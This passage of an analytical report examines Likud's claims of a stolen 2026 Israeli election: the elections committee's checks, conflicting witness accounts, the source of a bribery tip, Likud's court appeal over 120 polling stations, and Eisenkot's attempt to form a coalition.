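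The police thought the findings suggested at most a possible minor breach of the party-financing laws, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet has insufficient evidence for foreign interference case, police say*. On 12 November, Sohlberg wrote that the classified information "has not yet developed into actual evidence, and may not", but that the inquiry had to continue.

### Likud's threat and the vote on 4 November

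Likud wanted the Central Elections Committee to hear from Zini before approving the results. The party's lawyer, Ilan Bombach, asked for an urgent meeting, and Likud said it would oppose the results if Sohlberg refused. Halevi had already advised Netanyahu to vote against them, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu's election battle intensifies as Likud threatens to reject results* (2026). Ben-Gvir's party said it would vote against them in any case.

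Sohlberg answered that the committee had no authority to withhold approval, because its task was to tabulate the results. If he was right, a vote against approval would have been a protest with no legal basis.

Likud did not carry out its threat in full. When the committee's five-member presidium voted on 4 November, Sohlberg and the representatives of Yesh Atid and Blue and White approved the results. Bombach, for Likud, and the representative of Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party allied with Netanyahu, abstained. The full committee later also approved the results. Halevi resigned from the committee, saying it could not approve "the choice of the rulers of Qatar, Iran, or Turkey".

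### What the committee checked

That morning, the committee had announced that it had found no sign that the integrity of the election had been harmed or the results changed. About 250 public-service lawyers had worked with its staff for six days. They examined the protocols (the record sheets that polling officials fill in) from 9,069 of the 12,018 regular polling stations, or about 75%. That was 78% more stations than the committee had checked after the 2022 election.

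At 350 stations, the reviewers also examined the voting materials, including ballot slips and voter registers. Parties had sent 2,452 complaints and queries about 1,350 stations, and the public had sent another 1,239 about 750 stations. The committee said it had checked all of them and corrected the record where necessary.

These checks are strong evidence that officials counted and recorded the votes accurately. They are weaker evidence about what people did outside the booths, and the deeper examination covered only about 3% of regular stations. Likud therefore had a reasonable argument that an accurate count did not resolve complaints about bribery or intimidation.

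Sagi Keisler, Likud's representative for election integrity, went further and said that 1,281 complaints "remain unaddressed". This contradicts the committee's account, unless he meant that the committee had read them but done too little. On 12 November, Likud wrote to Sohlberg that the authorities had not properly investigated its complaints, according to Israel National News' *Likud demands thorough investigation into suspected election fraud* (2026).

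Channel 12 later reported that the committee had examined roughly 800 complaints from Likud and found only about five that warranted further examination. Some of the others were duplicates, and some cited several recordings of one incident as evidence of a wider phenomenon. There were some irregularities, at least in records that needed correcting. It is unclear how many corrections the committee made, but none is known to have shifted a seat between parties.

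### One video from Rahat, three stories

Allegations of bribery depended on witnesses, and a video from Rahat shows how unreliable their accounts could become when retold. Someone filmed it on a phone in the yard of the Al-Hikma school, which served as a polling station. As Zommer points out on the news site Ha-Makom, the video shows only a white plastic table, several young men sitting beside it and a sheikh in a white robe standing behind them.

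| Version | Who the witness was | What he said somebody offered | For which party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 14, 29 October | An observer at a polling station | 800 shekels for two people | Ra'am |
| Ad Kan, 1 November | A member of the polling station committee | Fuel cards worth 400 shekels, or 800 shekels for two photographed votes | Joint List |
| Channel 14, a later episode | The speaker in the title | 600 shekels | "Ra'am or the Joint List" |

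Likud and the Religious Zionist Party had sent about 2,000 observers to Arab polling stations, and in the first version of the story Channel 14 said openly that its material came from them. Ad Kan, a right-wing organisation, did not mention the parties and presented its witness as a member of the polling station committee, but Zommer found that he was a Likud observer. Ad Kan's later version was also more violent. Channel 14 had said that an armed man made the offer, while Ad Kan described a "lynching" in which two Jews faced 50 Bedouin.

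Ad Kan's version also included envelopes with green Arabic writing. Police had found green shirts and envelopes with Arabic writing in the Negev, so the witness may have seen something similar, or somebody may have taken the detail from the news.

None of this rules out a bribe offer in Rahat. An honest witness can misremember a sum, and two observers might describe the same evening differently. But a witness who says somebody tried to buy his vote ought to remember which party it was for. The video cannot settle the matter because it shows neither money nor an offer. Channel 14's photograph of the crumpled slip had the same weakness.

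Hostility on X grew as these stories spread. Zommer cites a FakeReporter finding that there were 428% more posts against Arabs two days after the election than on election day, with 9,069 mentions in a day. The committee checked the same number of polling stations, so one figure may have been copied in place of the other by mistake.

### Who tipped off the police

The case for bribery weakened further in November. After a meeting with the Shin Bet on 17 November, the committee said there was no evidence of bribes on a scale that could have affected the results. *Shin Bet Chief declares* (Baruch, 2026) attributes the same conclusion to Zini. His view carries extra weight because he had pressed for an investigation of Arab lawmakers two weeks earlier.

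By then, none of the seven suspects faced charges. The Associated Press's *Claims by Netanyahu’s party of a 'stolen' Israeli election unravel* (2026) traces the accusation to Danny Greenberg, a former adviser to Netanyahu on Arab affairs. Greenberg said he got the tip from a member of the Joint List, whom he would not name, and passed it to Netanyahu's chief of staff. Ynet reported that Greenberg had worked in Likud's campaign headquarters and that the chief of staff admitted passing on the information.

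Netanyahu had presented the arrests as the police's own discovery, but the information came through his office. Voters would probably have judged the arrests differently had they known this. A tip from a political rival can still be true, and police have to investigate credible reports of bribery whoever makes them. The Associated Press found no sign that Netanyahu was personally involved in wrongdoing, and it is unclear whether he knew about the tip when he spoke on election day.

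On 16 November, the police commissioner ordered an internal inquiry and asked for conclusions within a week. Baharav-Miara stopped it the same day. Ynet reports that she wanted to consult the state attorney first because many of the allegations concerned the police. Maariv reports that Greenberg has asked her to complete the examination of his role. No outcome is known.

### Netanyahu and the testimony website

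In November, after the committee's findings, Netanyahu posted a link on Telegram to Kalpi26 (a *kalpi* is a polling station or ballot box), a website he described as a collection of all the testimonies about violations of election integrity. Moshe Cohen-Eliya, a law professor and Channel 14 commentator, had launched the site on 5 November and asked the public for material.

The Palestine News Network reported on 22 November that the site's witnesses are anonymous, with blurred faces, and give too little detail for anyone to check their accounts. Some may have good reason to fear being recognised. A court or an elections committee can question such people while protecting them, which a reader of the website cannot do.

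### The appeal over 120 polling stations

Likud appealed to the Jerusalem District Court on 25 November, after the court had extended its deadline. A week and a half earlier, the party had asked for more time to examine hundreds of polling stations. It challenged 120, about 1% of the regular stations, and asked for a new vote at all of them, or at least 95. Ettinger (אטינגר, 2026), in *הליכוד הגישה ערעור רשמי על תוצאות הבחירות ב-120 קלפיות* ("Likud files official appeal over election results at 120 polling stations"), writes that the appeal was all that remained of the "stolen election" campaign.

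Likud mainly alleges that people inside 95 polling stations in 41 Arab communities recorded who had voted, or how many, and told their parties, which then urged people who had not yet voted to do so. It also alleges breaches of ballot secrecy at 53 stations, such as people entering voting booths without permission or photographing ballot slips. The 95 stations include some in Sakhnin and Rahat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud appeals election results, seeks reruns at 120 polling stations*.

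If the allegation is true, the parties broke a rule that the Supreme Court had confirmed shortly before the election. Likud had challenged Sohlberg's original ban on passing on voters' names and later defended sending anonymous totals, which the court prohibited on 22 October by two votes to one. On election day, Bennett's party accused Likud itself of tracking voters, which Likud denied. A party may still rely on a rule it opposed, and Likud says it obeyed this one while its rivals gained an advantage.

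Likud alleges that its rivals used forbidden information to bring real voters to the polls. Its case is not mainly about forged or invented votes, which is what people ordinarily mean by a stolen election.

Political scientist Avraham Diskin argues in an expert opinion that the rise in Arab turnout and the voting patterns raise suspicions of prohibited activity worth at least three seats. Three seats represent about 120,000 votes, but the 120 challenged stations have only about 73,000 registered voters in total, based on an average of about 610 per regular station. Diskin's estimate therefore requires similar activity at many stations that Likud has not challenged.

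Likud's other, more modest calculation is that if Ra'am lost 6,679 votes, one seat could pass to Shas. Netanyahu's camp would then have 54 seats instead of 53, still seven short of a majority. Ra'am would have to lose an average of 56 votes at each of the 120 stations, which is conceivable. The legal test is whether an irregularity could have affected the distribution of seats, even if it would not have changed the government.

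The grounds of the appeal differ considerably from what Netanyahu told voters on election day:

| Claim | Did Netanyahu make it on election day? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Arab turnout was alarmingly high | Yes, as a warning | Part of the appeal, now as a sign of prohibited activity |
| Somebody was spoiling right-wing slips | Yes, through Channel 14's report | Not among the known grounds of the appeal |
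| Ra'am was buying votes | Yes | No charges known, and no evidence of an effect on the results |
| Foreign money raised Arab turnout | Not known | Under investigation, without public proof |
| Arab parties tracked voters illegally | Not known | Before the court |
| People breached ballot secrecy in Arab towns | Not known | Before the court |

The claim about spoiled slips seems to have served its purpose within a day. The claim about turnout lasted because the underlying fact was true, although Likud had changed its explanation for it. The AI picture of Sakhnin has no known role in the appeal, and Likud did not need the picture once it had turnout figures and affidavits.

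The court is not known to have ruled on the appeal by early December. Yashar accused Likud of "denying the will of the people".

### Netanyahu's position in early December

The new Knesset took office on 10 November despite the fraud claims. Two days earlier, President Isaac Herzog had tasked Eisenkot with forming a government. Azulay (2026) reports in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* that 67 lawmakers recommended him. That is also the number of lawmakers outside Netanyahu's bloc, so they all appear to have recommended him.

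Eisenkot struggled to turn the recommendations he had received into a coalition. By Sunday 6 December, when his four weeks were due to expire at midnight, he had agreements covering only 47 seats, after one ally defected. Bennett said he would vote against a government that relied on Arab lawmakers. His own party's members defied him and announced they would join Yashar, according to Associated Press' *Eisenkot has until midnight to form a new Israeli government, unseat Netanyahu* (2026). Eisenkot was also negotiating with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party with seven seats.

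Eisenkot could still ask Herzog for another 14 days. If he failed to build a broad coalition, he planned to swear in a minority government, which needs only more votes in favour than against (Lubell, 2026, *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era*). He would probably need the Arab parties' cooperation to win that vote. Netanyahu remained prime minister in the meantime, and Eisenkot said he would call another election if the minority government failed too.
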